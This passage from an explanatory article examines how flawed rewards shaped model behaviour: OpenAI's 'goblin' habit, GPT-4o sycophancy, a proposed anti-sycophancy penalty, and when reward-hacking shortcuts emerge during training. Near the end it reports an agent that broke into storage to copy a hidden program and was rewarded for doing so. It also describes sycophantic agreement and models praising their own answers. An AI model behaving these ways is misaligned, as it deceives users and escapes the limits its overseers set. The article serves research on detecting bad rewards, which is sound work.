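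The 76.2% figure measures how widespread the tendency was, but not how large. It also doesn't show that the word itself raised the reward. Outputs with goblins may have been more playful, and the playfulness may have raised the reward instead. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and rescoring the output, much as Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward model on edited summaries. It doesn't report such a test. Training would make goblins more common under either explanation.

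### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins also became more common without them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both settings. For example, if they rose from 1% to 5% of Nerdy responses, they might have risen from 0.01% to 0.05% of the others. The habit could therefore spread beyond Nerdy responses and still be far more common in them.

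This is probably because the model uses the same parameters in every setting, which also helped InstructGPT follow instructions in languages that were rare in its training data.

Reused outputs then created a feedback loop. A new model that learns by imitating an earlier model's responses picks up any word that a reward has made common in them, even before its own reward training starts. OpenAI searched the examples it had used for this stage of GPT-5.5's training and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were relevant to the question.

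Imitation alone would keep the word "goblin" at its existing rate. The rate grows only if something favours outputs that contain the word. Suppose it appears in 1 in 1,000 responses, and the reward doubles its frequency before each new round of imitation. After five rounds, it appears in 32 in 1,000. Removing the reward then stops the growth, but a model that imitates the old responses will still use the word in about 3% of its responses. OpenAI therefore had to correct both the reward and the data.

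OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before it found the cause. The new model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality.

OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people noticed the instruction after GPT-5.5's release, and that the attention apparently led OpenAI to publish its explanation. The instruction suppressed the habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted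 the goblins back in Codex.

Other habits are harder to filter. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often a model drops a correct answer when a user objects, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 11 objections. It found that a model can become more likely to give in after training on preference data generated by another model, even when the data is neutral. Searching such data for telltale words wouldn't find the cause.

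### What outsiders can check

OpenAI investigated itself in both cases, and nobody outside the company can repeat the work without its reward signals and training data. The goblin account has stronger evidence, because OpenAI compared outputs for the same tasks and tracked the habit through training. The GPT-4o account relies more on the timing of the changes and on OpenAI's judgement of their effects.

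The goblin account includes a chart of how common the words were over time, but its text gives relative increases and shares, not the percentage of responses that contained a goblin. A rise of 175%, to 2.75 times the original rate, could be from 1 in 100,000 responses to 2.75 in 100,000, which few users would notice, or from 1 in 100 to 2.75 in 100, which many would.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, posted on the forum LessWrong before OpenAI's explanation, mentions that LM Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, also saw the rise in its own traffic. The post's author tried to reproduce the habit and mostly failed. When asked what they would discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure, five GPT models mentioned goblins in only 2 of 100 responses, and GPT-5.5 never did. The author took these results as evidence against human-feedback training as the cause.

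A test this small can easily miss a habit like this. If a word appears in 1 in 1,000 ordinary responses, there is a 99% chance that a sample of ten won't include it. OpenAI could detect the change because it had records of an enormous number of conversations, and it could find the setting where the word was most common.

### Why better training would have made it worse

The model was already learning what it was rewarded for, so more attempts, better starting examples or longer training wouldn't have helped, though they may help a generator with a low hit rate. A more effective training algorithm would have produced more flattery and more goblins. Larger batches wouldn't have averaged out the errors in the rewards, because those errors were systematic rather than random.

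Stopping earlier or using a stronger KL penalty could have limited both the damage and what the model learned from the useful parts of the reward. To remove the cause, OpenAI had to change what it rewarded.

The two rewards were wrong in different ways. Thumbs-up ratings may measure very accurately whether users like an answer, but OpenAI also wanted honest answers. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't have helped with that, so the ratings needed to be balanced by a signal for honesty. The Nerdy reward was supposed to recognise a playful style but gave too much credit to one sign of it, which more varied examples of playful writing might have corrected.

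Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest counterweight that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It is a penalty on every answer that agrees with a false claim:

penalty = β × log (average of e^(score/β) for agreeing answers / average of e^(score/β) for correcting answers)

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty, and the averages are over the original generator's answers. If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. If every agreeing answer scores 2.3 and every correcting answer scores 2.0, the penalty is 0.3, which cancels the agreeing answers' lead. The model then agrees with false claims exactly as often as it did before training.

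Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty mathematically but did not train a model with it. To apply it, developers would need software that detects both false claims and agreement with them. Agreement can be subtle, for example when an answer mentions only the facts that support the user's view. A generator trained against an unreliable detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

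Rewarding the wrong habit is riskier when models act as agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program. Instead, it broke into the place where the program was stored and copied it, and it received a reward that reinforced the behaviour.

### Looking for a bad reward before launch

OpenAI's goblin audit and the experiment by Shapira and colleagues used essentially the same test, comparing the scores of outputs for the same prompt with and without some feature. Developers can run this test on the current generator's outputs before training to see which way the reward will push at first. They can repeat it for length, flattery, jokes or any other feature they can detect.

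It is hard to know which features to test. OpenAI included goblins because one researcher happened to notice them, and its testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o but didn't identify it as sycophancy. Comparing outputs from before and after training can suggest candidates, since a word or style that suddenly becomes common is worth testing even if nobody has complained about it.

The timing of the checks matters too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recorded when shortcuts became established in models trained on scores from written criteria. In training on HealthBench, a set of health questions, a shortcut in tone appeared at about step 68, one in word choice at about step 91, and the habit of praising its own answer at about step 460. On another dataset, VerInstruct, the corresponding word-choice shortcut appeared at about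 step 116, one in formatting at about step 301, and self-praise at about step 478. A single check at step 100 would have caught only two of these six habits.
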